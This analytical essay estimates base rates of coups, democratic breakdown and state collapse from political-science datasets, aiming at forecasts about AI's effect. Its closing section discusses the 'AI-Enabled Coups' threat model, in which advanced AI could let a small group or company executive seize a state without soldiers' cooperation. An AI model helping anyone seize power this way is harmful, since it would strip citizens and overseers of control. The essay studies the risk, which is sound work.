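The yearly risk that a country starts backsliding is lower than the share of countries on the list (44 out of 179, or 25 per cent), because backsliding usually lasts for years and a country stays on the list throughout. Nord and colleagues identified ten new cases in 2025. If all ten had begun that year, the rate among countries not already on the list would have been about 7 per cent. The true rate may be lower, because a slow decline can begin well before it is large enough to detect.

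Most backsliding also falls short of regime change. The list includes autocracies that have become harsher and democracies where voters can still remove the government. Italy and the United Kingdom are among the new cases. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Their measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, but they find that the country's elections have so far remained largely unaffected. If a regime is defined by how a country chooses its rulers, the United States had not changed its regime by the end of 2025.

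For the question about executive coups in OECD countries, the V-Dem figures suggest a higher starting rate than the quiet 1990s and 2000s would. They do not give the rate itself, because the question uses a different threshold from V-Dem's.

### What researchers count as collapse

GSDRC's *State Failure, State Collapse and State Re-construction* argues for distinguishing state failure from state collapse, and both from civil war. The Political Instability Task Force, however, counted revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, adverse regime changes and mass killings of ethnic or political groups all as state failure. It could therefore count a country as a case of state failure even if the country's ministries, courts and police all still worked.

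Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2020), in *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions*, criticise that approach as too broad for research on causes. They treat collapse as the extreme end of state weakness. By their definition, a state has collapsed only if it fails all three tests from their earlier work, on rules, force and taxes, for at least six consecutive months. A state that has lost half its territory to rebels but still taxes and polices the other half has not collapsed.

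Johais and colleagues found 17 cases under this definition, all of which began between 1960 and 2007. The later study excluded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, because foreign armies had invaded, and examined the other 15. The table classifies these 15 by the researchers' results. "Very poor" means an income per head of at most 5 per cent of the world average.

| Year collapse began | Country | Political groups had armed themselves | Very poor | Political transition in the year before |
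|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Congo-Kinshasa | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1960 | Laos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1975 | Lebanon | Yes | No | No |
| 1979 | Afghanistan | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1979 | Chad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1985 | Uganda | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1990 | Liberia | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1991 | Georgia | Yes | No | No |
| 1991 | Somalia | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1992 | Angola | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1992 | Bosnia-Herzegovina | Yes | No | No |
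| 1992 | Tajikistan | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1996 | Zaire (Congo-Kinshasa) | No | Yes | No |
| 1998 | Guinea-Bissau | No | Yes | No |
| 1998 | Sierra Leone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lambach and colleagues note that four of these states, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Georgia, Tajikistan and Congo-Kinshasa (in 1960), never had a meaningful state presence after independence. Excluding them leaves 11 collapses of established states without a foreign invasion. None of these occurred in a rich country with a long record of democracy.

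### A yearly rate for collapse

There were roughly 7,500 country-years of independence between 1960 and 2007. Using all 17 cases:

17 ÷ 7,500 = 0.0023, or about 0.2 per cent a year

The average country has about a 2 per cent chance of state collapse over ten years. An autocratic regime was roughly twenty times as likely to end in a given year as a state was to collapse. If only the 11 established states that collapsed without an invasion are counted, the yearly rate of collapse falls to 0.15 per cent.

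The list stops in 2007, and several later crises might belong on it. Lambach and colleagues mention Syria, Libya, Mali, Yemen and the Central African Republic as countries that have revived interest in state collapse, but do not score them. If all five counted as collapses, the rate for 2008 to 2025 would be about 0.15 per cent a year. Adding Sudan since 2023 and Haiti since 2024 would raise it to about 0.2 per cent. Uncertainty about recent cases is therefore unlikely to change the rate much, and there is no sign of a steep rise.

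The forecast question on state collapse covers about 160 countries with more than one million people. At a collapse rate of 0.15 to 0.23 per cent a year, they would have two to four collapses in ten years without any contribution from AI. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the test for whether AI caused a collapse.

### What came before collapse

Lambach and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out what distinguished collapse from lesser crises. They coded each case "yes" or "no" on conditions such as whether government revenue had fallen, and looked for combinations that appeared in the collapses but in none of the comparison cases.

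They compared each collapse with a serious crisis that a similar country survived, such as Mali's in 1991 or Ethiopia's in 1974. Where possible, they also compared it with an earlier or later crisis in the same country. Uganda, for example, survived Idi Amin's coup in 1971 but collapsed in 1985. There were 28 comparison crises in all.

The most common condition, present in 13 of the 15 collapses, was that political groups had armed themselves. But groups had also armed themselves in crises that did not end in collapse. In the comparison across countries, armed groups led to collapse when the country was also very poor, when government revenue had recently fallen, or when politics had split into factions along identities older than the state. Very poor countries with strong local identities of this kind could also collapse without widespread arming, as Zaire and Guinea-Bissau did.

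The comparison within countries concerns when states collapse. Some collapsed soon after a political transition, and some when armed groups confronted each other in factional politics. Others, including Zaire, Liberia and Somalia, collapsed after a repressive government lost foreign aid.

Militias that answered to the ruler personally, outside the official army and budget, were another warning sign. Nine of the 15 collapsing states had them, compared with only one of the 15 similar countries that survived. That 90 per cent collapse rate among states with such militias overstates the risk in the world at large, because the researchers chose their cases so that half were collapses, when in reality survivors vastly outnumber them. With nine conditions and so few cases, some of the combinations may also be due to chance, and Lambach and colleagues present them as hypotheses for closer study.

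According to the findings, states that collapsed had usually already lost their monopoly of force, their money or both. For AI to cause the collapse of a state with neither problem, it would have to create one or both of them first, or cause collapse in a way not seen in the historical cases.

### Somalia, step by step

General Mohamed Siad Barre took power in Somalia in a coup in 1969. He invaded Ethiopia in 1977 and had lost the war by the following spring. Officers tried to overthrow him in April 1978 and failed. Lambach and colleagues compare this crisis with the state's collapse in 1991 because the Somali state survived the earlier crisis.

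The Somali state lost control of violence first, beginning in the north. Exiles founded the Somali National Movement in 1981, and in May 1988 its fighters attacked the northern cities of Hargeisa and Burao. The government bombed Hargeisa to drive them out, which destroyed much of the city and led many northerners to support the rebels. Other armed movements, each based largely on one clan, formed in the centre and south.

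Barre's government depended heavily on foreign aid, which donors then cut as the Cold War wound down and reports of the bombing spread. Lambach and colleagues find that revenue was falling before the collapse, and that Somalia combined harsh repression with a loss of aid. That combination was absent in 1978. Without money, the government could not pay soldiers or officials properly, and many lived off bribes and looting or left to join their clan's militia.

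By 1990 the Somali government controlled little outside the capital. Fighting reached Mogadishu at the end of December, and President Siad Barre fled on 26 January 1991. Within days, one faction of the victorious rebels named a businessman, Ali Mahdi Mohamed, president. A rival commander, Mohamed Farrah Aidid, rejected him, and by November the two sides were shelling each other across the city. Looters had meanwhile stripped the ministries. By then no government could make binding rules even in the capital, where that ability had lasted longest.

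The battle for the capital lasted about four weeks. The state had lost its other functions over nearly three years, counting from the attack on Hargeisa, or more than twelve, counting from the defeat in Ethiopia. The warning signs had been visible for years, though someone who started watching in December 1990 would have seen a sudden collapse.

Some public functions continued after the Somali state collapsed. Clan elders still settled disputes under customary law, and Islamic courts took over some policing. Traders still used the Somali shilling, although no central bank backed it. In May 1991 leaders in the north declared an independent Somaliland, which built its own administration. Somalia had no national government until 2000, and the present federal government dates from 2012, so restoring the central state took far longer than destroying it.

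### Iran in 1979, where the offices stayed open

Iran's revolution was at least as dramatic as the events in Mogadishu. Strikes and huge demonstrations forced the shah to flee on 16 January 1979. A council he had left behind tried to rule, and revolutionaries arrested most of the powerful officials they could find. On 1 April the new rulers declared an Islamic republic. Clerics replaced courtiers at the top and rewrote the rules for choosing leaders.

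Yet Lambach and colleagues use Iran as an example of state survival. The strikers went back to work when the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, told them to. The army declared itself neutral and, after purges, served the new government. Ministries had new heads but kept paying salaries and collecting revenue, mostly from oil.

Iran differed from Somalia mainly because one coalition could claim the whole state as soon as the old regime fell. Lambach and colleagues argue more generally that a state can usually avoid collapse if a new coalition of elites quickly replaces a broken one. In Mogadishu the rebels had agreed only on removing Barre. Iran's revolutionaries also fought each other, but Khomeini's side was strong enough to win without dividing the country.

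### The step from regime change to collapse

Seven of the 15 collapses came within a year after a political transition. Dividing those seven by the 226 autocratic regimes that ended suggests that about 3 per cent of regime changes were followed by collapse. The true share is probably lower, because Congo's transition in 1960 was its independence from Belgium, which is not among the 226, and Lambach and colleagues count as transitions some shifts that did not end a regime. With Djuve and colleagues' longer list, the share is closer to 1 per cent. Even if all 17 collapses resulted from regime changes, the share would be under 8 per cent.

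States have also rarely collapsed soon after a successful coup. Laos in 1960, Afghanistan in 1979, Uganda in 1985 and Sierra Leone in 1998 collapsed within about eighteen months of one. Those four cases are about 2 per cent of the 227 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list for 1950–2010.

The chance of state collapse in the year after a regime change is low, at 1 to 3 per cent, but this is between four and thirteen times the average yearly rate. Part of the difference arises because weak states have more regime changes. Still, the removal of a government does seem to create a dangerous period, particularly where armed groups are waiting.

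Forecasters therefore cannot treat evidence that AI makes regime change more likely as equally strong evidence that it makes state collapse more likely. If AI added 10 percentage points to the chance that a regime falls within a decade, it would add between 0.1 and 0.3 points to the chance that the state collapses, assuming the historical share of regime falls that involve collapse. A forecaster who claims more would need to explain why regimes brought down with the help of AI would leave less of the state intact than others did.

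### Why countries fall together

In most years between 1880 and the First World War, between 1 and 5 per cent of the regimes in Djuve and colleagues' data broke down. In 1848 about 20 per cent did. If there were 90 regimes, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of ending that year, the chance that 18 or more would end is less than one in a million, so the regimes of 1848 clearly did not fall independently.

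After the revolution in Paris in late February 1848, regimes changed in several European countries in March, as crowds copied the French and frightened rulers offered constitutions. Some of the new regimes were very brief. A provisional government in the Italian duchy of Modena lasted from 22 March to 8 August. In December the Prussian king took back much of what he had conceded, which Djuve and colleagues record as a self-coup. A wave of revolutions can therefore add to the count twice, once when old regimes fall and again when they return.

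The wave of 1989–91 had a common cause, the retreat of the Soviet Union, which had kept communist governments in power across eastern Europe. Geddes and colleagues follow the 16 countries that were communist in 1988. Five ceased to exist within a few years: Czechoslovakia, East Germany, South Yemen, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Warlords took control of Afghanistan. Of the other ten, five became democracies and five kept their old regimes.

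A state can cease to exist without collapsing. East Germany joined West Germany, and Czechoslovakia divided into two states whose officials carried on working. The break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, by contrast, produced three of the 17 collapses on the list, in Bosnia, Georgia and Tajikistan. The end of the Cold War also cut off aid to governments in Africa, including Somalia's and Liberia's. Six of the 17 collapses began from 1990 to 1992, whereas none began between 1961 and 1974.

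In 2011 protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, but most regimes survived. Four had fallen when Geddes and colleagues wrote in 2014, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. They gave Tunisia and Egypt a 67 per cent chance of democracy and Libya and Yemen 50 per cent, based on the record of similar regimes since 1990, and warned that the violence of the transitions would lower the odds. They also cautioned against using the communist countries as a guide to the Arab ones. Only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president suspended parliament in 2021. The cases in a wave share a cause, so they provide less information than the same number of separate events.

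Explanations of waves usually combine imitation, the loss of a shared patron and a common economic shock, and sometimes add faster communications. A forecaster who ignores waves will get the spread of outcomes wrong even if the average is right, because quiet decades and decades in which many countries fall are both more common than a formula that treats countries as independent implies. The same problem would arise with AI if a new system became available in a hundred countries in the same month and weakened their governments, because their risks would rise together. A calm year would then be weaker evidence against the danger than it seems.

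### The upheavals of 2024 to 2026

If about 5 per cent of dictatorships end each year, two or three of the 54 that Geddes and colleagues counted in 2010 would end in a typical year. Two prominent cases in 2024 therefore do not exceed the historical rate.

In Bangladesh, student protests over government jobs grew into a mass uprising, and Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August 2024. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus took office three days later. Many police officers stayed away from their stations for days, so one function of the state failed, but for far less than the six months required to count as state collapse.

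In Syria, as in Somalia, only the last stage was quick, though Syria looks like the strongest case for sudden collapse. During more than thirteen years of civil war, Bashar al-Assad's government had lost large parts of the country and come to depend on Russia and Iran. Rebels then began an offensive on 27 November 2024 and reached Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled. His prime minister stayed to hand over the ministries, and the rebels, who had governed the province of Idlib, moved their own administrators into them. They later dissolved the old army, and armed groups beyond their control remained, so Syria still had some of the conditions that preceded collapse elsewhere.

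Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on 9 September 2025, a day after police shot dead young protesters in Kathmandu. Crowds set fire to the parliament and the Supreme Court. Within the week a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, was leading an interim government with a mandate to hold elections under the existing constitution. The government fell, but Nepal kept its regime and its state.

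On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The following month, the clerics who choose the leader appointed his son Mojtaba. As in Egypt after Sadat's assassination, the regime replaced its leader under its own rules, though Iran did so during a war.

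## Estimating the risk for one country

To judge the risk of a coup in Niger, a forecaster needs a yearly rate. The world average would understate the risk in Niger and overstate it in Norway. Niger's own history is a better guide. The country had successful coups in 1974, 1996, 1999, 2010 and 2023, but five events are too few to give a reliable rate, and Niger today has little in common with Niger in 1974.

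The table applies four reference classes to the same country. The last row covers the eight African countries that have had a successful coup since 2020, counting each country from its first coup in that period. This gives about 23 country-years by the end of 2025, during which Mali and Burkina Faso each had a second successful coup.

| Reference class | Successful coups | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years |
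|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 2011–2023 | 18 | 0.7% | 7% |
| African countries, 2020–2025 | 10 | 3.1% | 27% |
| Niger since independence in 1960 | 5 | 7.6% | 55% |
| African countries after a first coup since 2020 | 2 | 8.7% | 60% |

The estimate for Niger ranges from 7 to 60 per cent across the rows, depending only on the comparison class used. The narrowest class contains just two coups in 23 country-years, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 31 per cent a year. A statistical model can avoid the trade-off between a close match and a large sample, because it can use the whole world's record and still give each country a risk based on its own traits.

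### A model with four predictors

The best-known model of this kind comes from the Political Instability Task Force. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, covered every country with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. They set out to forecast the onset of instability two years ahead, and counted three kinds of event:

- civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people, and at least 100 a year
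- adverse regime changes, mostly drops of six or more points on the Polity scale within three years, but also state collapses and radical revolutions
- genocides and mass killings of political opponents

They merged events that occurred in the same country less than five years apart. This gave 141 episodes of instability in about 7,500 country-years, so an episode began in about 1.9 per cent of country-years.

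"Instability" in this sense is a poor substitute for "coup". The list includes an episode in the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982 because of the conflict in Northern Ireland. It also includes Burkina Faso's coup of 1980, but not the country's coups of 1982, 1983 and 1987, which replaced one set of unelected rulers with another.

Because onsets are rare, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. They compared each country that became unstable with three stable countries from the same region. For an African country where instability began in 1969, for example, they randomly picked three African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. They had usable data for 117 onsets, which they compared with 351 stable cases. They then drew two more sets of stable cases to check that the results did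 not depend on which ones were picked.

They tried dozens of variables and kept four. One was the type of regime, which they sorted into five categories by how openly a country chose its chief executive and how freely people could compete in politics. The others were infant mortality relative to the world average, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state-led discrimination against a minority.

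| Condition | Compared with | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 37 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbours | Conflict in fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality higher than in 75% of countries | Higher than in 25% | 6.6 |
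| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but the elections are flawed or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism means that polarised blocs fight for narrow interests and refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before the coup of 2006. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a full autocracy had a 0.5 per cent chance of an onset, multiplying its odds by 37 would give an otherwise similar partial democracy with factionalism a chance of about 16 per cent. The multiplier is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 14 to 101, which would put the chance between 6 and 34 per cent.

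The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the finding about factionalism was partly circular, because the Polity coders treat low-level political violence as a sign of factionalism. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding direct measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of factionalism barely changed, which suggests the coders were measuring more than existing unrest.

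With these four variables, the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the onsets and 82 per cent of the stable cases. A model using James Fearon and David Laitin's variables, which included income, population and mountainous terrain, correctly classified about 71 per cent of each on nearly the same data. Neural networks did not do substantially better than the four-variable model, although Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need something more complex.

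### Why most of the alarms are false

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a test closer to real forecasting. They imagined an analyst who has the model in 1994. In each of the next ten years, she ranks all the stable countries using only data from earlier years, and raises an alarm for the 20% with the highest scores.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 | 251 |
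| No alarm | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The analyst would have caught 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86 per cent, and correctly passed over 81 per cent of the stable country-years. Yet only 18 of her 251 alarms, about 7 per cent, would have come true. Stable country-years outnumbered onsets by 58 to one, so a modest error rate among them produced far more alarms than all the onsets together. The general formula is:

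P(onset if alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With a hit rate of 86 per cent, a false alarm rate of 19 per cent and a base rate of 1.7 per cent, about 7 per cent of warnings would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the analyst would have had to cut the false alarm rate to about 1.5 per cent without missing any more onsets.

State collapse is even rarer, with a yearly rate of about 0.2 per cent, so a model that forecast it just as accurately would be right in fewer than one alarm in a hundred.

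The model's alarms were still useful. Instability followed 7.2 per cent of them, compared with 0.3 per cent of country-years without an alarm. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this usefulness. A forecaster who always predicted stability would have missed every case of instability but been right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the model.

When Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on all countries, the top tenth by risk contained 14 onsets of instability in about 125 country-years, or 11 per cent. In their matched samples, 87 per cent of the cases in the top tenth became unstable, but that figure is easy to misread because they had built those samples so that a quarter of the cases were onsets.

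### Whether forecasts hold up in later years

The test covered 1995 to 2004. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy varied a good deal over time, peaked in those years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, were not enough to explain the decline. Two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The hit rate of 86 per cent comes from the model's best decade, so it is probably too high to expect in the 2030s.

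More data and computing power have not clearly solved the problem. A team at V-Dem trained machine-learning models on about 450 variables to predict which countries would fall to a lower category on its regime scale, such as from liberal to electoral democracy. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) compared the team's forecasts for 2019–20 with those from his own models, which used about ten variables. Each method produced a list of the 20 electoral and 20 liberal democracies at greatest risk.

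Seven electoral democracies and four liberal ones then dropped a category. The V-Dem team's lists included three of the seven and three of the four, and Treisman's included four of the seven and all four liberal ones. But there were about 60 electoral and 40 liberal democracies at the time, so lists drawn at random would have included about two from each group. Treisman also chose his variables after the events. Eleven events are too few to show which method is better, or that either is much better than chance.

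Models can be better at predicting how many democracies will fail than which ones. Treisman fitted models to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity, and added up the predicted risks for 2000 to 2018. The models predicted 22 breakdowns under the Polity definition of democracy, which was the actual number. They were almost as close under two other definitions, but under V-Dem's they predicted 19 breakdowns when there were 40.

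### The income and age of democracies

The link between income and the survival of democracy is one of the most heavily studied in political science. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and counts how often democracies at each level of income gave way to dictatorship. Income is measured per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

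| Income per head | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock (2001) note in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* that, at these rates, the expected life of a democracy was eight years in the poorest group and 18 years in the next. Democracies with incomes above $6,055 seemed safe.

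The table covers only democracies. Przeworski and Limongi treat a run of dictators as one continuous dictatorship, even when ayatollahs replace a shah, so coups against dictators do not appear in their data. Dictatorships in countries with incomes under $1,000 became democracies in only 0.7 per cent of years, but the dictators were not necessarily secure.

The pattern also depends on the region. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income had only a modest effect there. Some poor democracies survived and some fairly rich ones failed. Treisman suggests that a few countries may explain this exception. When he dropped Argentina and Uruguay from a similar Latin American dataset, higher income again went with a lower risk of breakdown. Even so, a forecaster in 1975 would have been wrong to treat Argentina's income as much protection against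 breakdown.

Age seems to protect democracies as well. Treisman found that, leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 (in 2011 prices) or after more than 52 years. Earlier breakdowns raised the risk of another, at least by the Polity and V-Dem definitions. He then estimated the yearly risk for a country with the income and history of the United States:

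| Definition of democracy | Yearly risk | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |
| Polity | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| V-Dem (electoral democracy) | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Freedom House ("free") | 0.6% | 6% |

Using the Polity definition, Treisman put the risk of democratic breakdown in Germany in 1932 at 115 times the risk in the United States in 2018. The published version of the study, Treisman (2023), *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, also concludes that a breakdown in the United States is extremely unlikely.

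All four estimates of the risk are small, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. Nobody has observed enough rich old democracies to measure a risk of one in five million a year. The lowest estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that Treisman fitted to younger and poorer countries, extrapolated to a country far outside their range.

Later events also give reason for caution. Under V-Dem's stricter standard of liberal democracy, the richest country to lose that status had been Poland in 2016, with an income of about $25,000 per person, and the longest-lived liberal democracy to lose it had been Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States has now lost it with more than twice Poland's income and after more than fifty years. It remains an electoral democracy, so the records for outright breakdown have not changed. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues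 that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the West, especially in the United States.

### How much a record without breakdowns can rule out

If a kind of country has never had a breakdown, its observed rate is zero, but its risk is not. Suppose that the yearly risk is *p* and the record covers *N* country-years. The chance of seeing no breakdowns is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Any higher risk would have made such a clean record very unlikely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

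*p* = 3 ÷ *N*

With 1,500 country-years and no breakdowns, the bound would be 0.2 per cent a year. Thirty such countries over ten years make 300 country-years, so at that rate the chance of at least one breakdown would be 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk that high over the next decade.

The real records are shorter. Przeworski and Limongi count 619 country-years of democracy at incomes above $7,000 per person, with no democratic breakdowns. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post about the 2020 election, counts 1,076 country-years of democracies at least fifty years old, also with no breakdowns.

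| Record without a breakdown | Country-years | Upper bound per year | One country, ten years | At least one of 30 countries, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,500 | 0.20% | 2.0% | 45% |
| Democracies with incomes over $7,000 | 619 | 0.48% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Democracies at least fifty years old | 1,076 | 0.28% | 2.8% | 57% |

These figures are upper limits. For a best guess, the post uses the rule of succession, 1 ÷ (*N* + 2), which gives about 0.1 per cent a year for the older democracies. It contrasts this with Adam Przeworski's claim that the losing side in the United States would reject the result in one in 1.8 million elections. A thousand or so country-years are too few to support a figure that precise.

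Both zeros also depend on the researcher's choice of cutoff. The income class begins just above the richest democracy to have failed by 1990, so it was bound to contain no failures. Prices roughly doubled between 1985 and 2011, so $7,000 is about $14,000 in the prices that Treisman uses. Hungary has since stopped being a democracy, by V-Dem's definition, at an income of $26,000. For the age cutoff, the Lexical Index records a breakdown in Venezuela in 2008 after 51 years of democracy, and Polity records one in Greece in 1915 after 52 years. A single breakdown raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ *N* to about 4.7 ÷ *N*, or from 0.28 to 0.44 per cent a year.

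The post's main objection is that country-years are not independent, because a president affects the risk for a whole term and a recession can hit many countries at once. The post therefore treats the true sample as much smaller and estimates the risk at between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year.

Counting each four-year presidential term as one observation leaves the upper bound on the average yearly risk about the same, because there are a quarter as many observations but each covers four years. Shared shocks are a more serious problem. The old democracies went through the same few crises together after 1945, so their record doesn't show whether they would survive a different kind. Adding more country-years from the same calm decades would lower the calculated bound without reducing the risk in the next crisis.

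An average over all years also understates the danger in a year with clear warning signs. The post argues that a president who will not commit to accepting an election result could plausibly raise the risk to 5 or 10 per cent or more, though it does not claim to have measured this.

### Two estimates for 2027 to 2036

The table gives estimates for two kinds of country, with rough ranges in brackets. The estimates assume that AI has no effect, so that a forecaster can add its effect separately.

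| Outcome within ten years | Poor African state with a recent coup | Rich democracy over fifty years old |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | 40% (25–60%) | 0.5% (0.1–1.5%) |
| Breakdown of democracy by any route | Not applicable under a junta | 2% (0.4–6%) |
| State collapse | 5% (2–8%) | About 0.1% |

For the poor state, the best starting point is the record of African countries after a first coup since 2020, which gives about 9 per cent a year. But both of the repeat coups came within nine months of the first, so the risk probably falls as a junta settles in. The estimate uses 9 per cent a year for the first three years and 4 per cent, slightly above the recent African average, for the other seven:

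1 − 0.91³ × 0.96⁷ = 0.43, or about 40 per cent

The range runs from roughly the African average to the post-coup rate held constant for ten years. Niger belongs in the upper half. Its last successful coup was three years ago, but soldiers attempted another in August 2026, and the insurgency that divides the army continues. A country whose junta had ended its war and kept paying its officers would belong in the lower half.

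The world average risk of state collapse is about 2 per cent over ten years. In the test by Goldstone and colleagues, the fifth of countries at highest risk had 86 per cent of the onsets of political instability, about 4.3 times the average rate. If collapses are equally concentrated, a state in that fifth has a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year, or 8 per cent over ten years. Nobody has shown that collapses are this concentrated, so the estimate for such a state is 5 per cent, a compromise between 2 and 8. A state where armed groups already hold territory and revenue is falling should be at the top of that range.

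The 2 per cent estimate for the rich democracy is based on a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. This is about twice what the rule of succession gives for old democracies, to allow for shared shocks and the choice of cut-off, but it is below the upper bound of 0.28 per cent. The range comes from Treisman's Polity and Freedom House figures. In his count of breakdowns since 1972 by the Freedom House definition, incumbent leaders caused 76 per cent and coups 23 per cent, so the chance of a successful coup is about a quarter of the total. If 3 per cent of breakdowns led to state collapse, which is the top of the historical range for regime changes, the chance of collapse would be 0.06 per cent, rounded up for the estimate.

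An estimate of a 2 per cent chance of a breakdown by the end of 2036 is too low for the United States, given how far Congress's ability to constrain the president weakened in 2025. No dataset shows how much to raise the estimate, because no democracy so rich and so old has been in this position before. Multiplying the yearly risk by five would raise it to about 10 per cent, with nearly all of the risk coming from leaders already in office.

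## Testing the claim that AI lets a small group seize a state

People who try to seize a state need soldiers to obey them or at least stand aside. Forethought's report "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that advanced AI could remove that need. How much difference this would make depends on what soldiers have done in past coups, and why.

### Why soldiers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. He drew on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 attempts, according to his U.S. Naval War College staff profile, *Naunihal Singh*. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh treats coups as coordination games, situations where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition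 quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

When a coup begins, an officer has to guess which side his colleagues will back, because he may go to prison or die if he picks the loser. He also has reason to avoid a long fight. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of an unresolved coup, still haunts officers. Some officers say they backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they wanted the other side to win.

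A small calculation shows how fear of losing can outweigh an officer's politics. Suppose he scores 2 for ending up on the winning side when he prefers that side, 1 for ending up on the winning side when he prefers the other, and −5 for ending up on the losing side. If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, an officer who prefers the government will still join the coup when:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−5) > *p* × (−5) + (1 − *p*) × 2

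This holds when *p* is above 54 per cent. An officer who prefers the plotters joins when *p* is above 46 per cent, so the two behave alike unless the outcome looks very close. If being on the losing side carried no penalty, the thresholds would be 67 and 33 per cent, and the officers' politics would matter much more.

A minority of the army can therefore win. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explains that most of an army may favour the government and still give way, because no unit knows whether the others would fight. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the Soviet coup of 1991 failed although the senior officers supported it. According to Singh, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters.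 The plotters then doubted that their own soldiers would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

### Whether rank brings credibility or firepower

Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts, of which 238 (51 per cent) succeeded. He finds that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. Albrecht and colleagues sorted the leaders in their own data by whether they belonged to the political elite, and found that coups led by members of the elite succeeded much more often.

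| Leaders of the attempt, 1950–2017 | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

Political position and military rank usually go together, but not always. Albrecht and colleagues count Egypt's 1954 coup as an elite coup because its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sat on the ruling junta, although he was only a colonel.

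Singh argues that senior generals succeed more often because people believe them when they claim that the army is behind them. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, objects that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more firepower. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues instead that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often.

The disagreement affects how much AI could help an outsider seize power. If generals win because of their firepower, a company executive with enough armed drones would have much of what a general has. If they win because officers believe their claim to be in charge, the executive would still have to convince an army that had never taken his orders.

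Capozza also argues that plotters act as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of execution, which would explain why about half of all coups succeed even in periods with few attempts. If this is right, AI that made coups easier would mainly increase the number of attempts, and a forecaster who watched only the success rate could miss the change.

### Coups that beliefs about the winner do not explain

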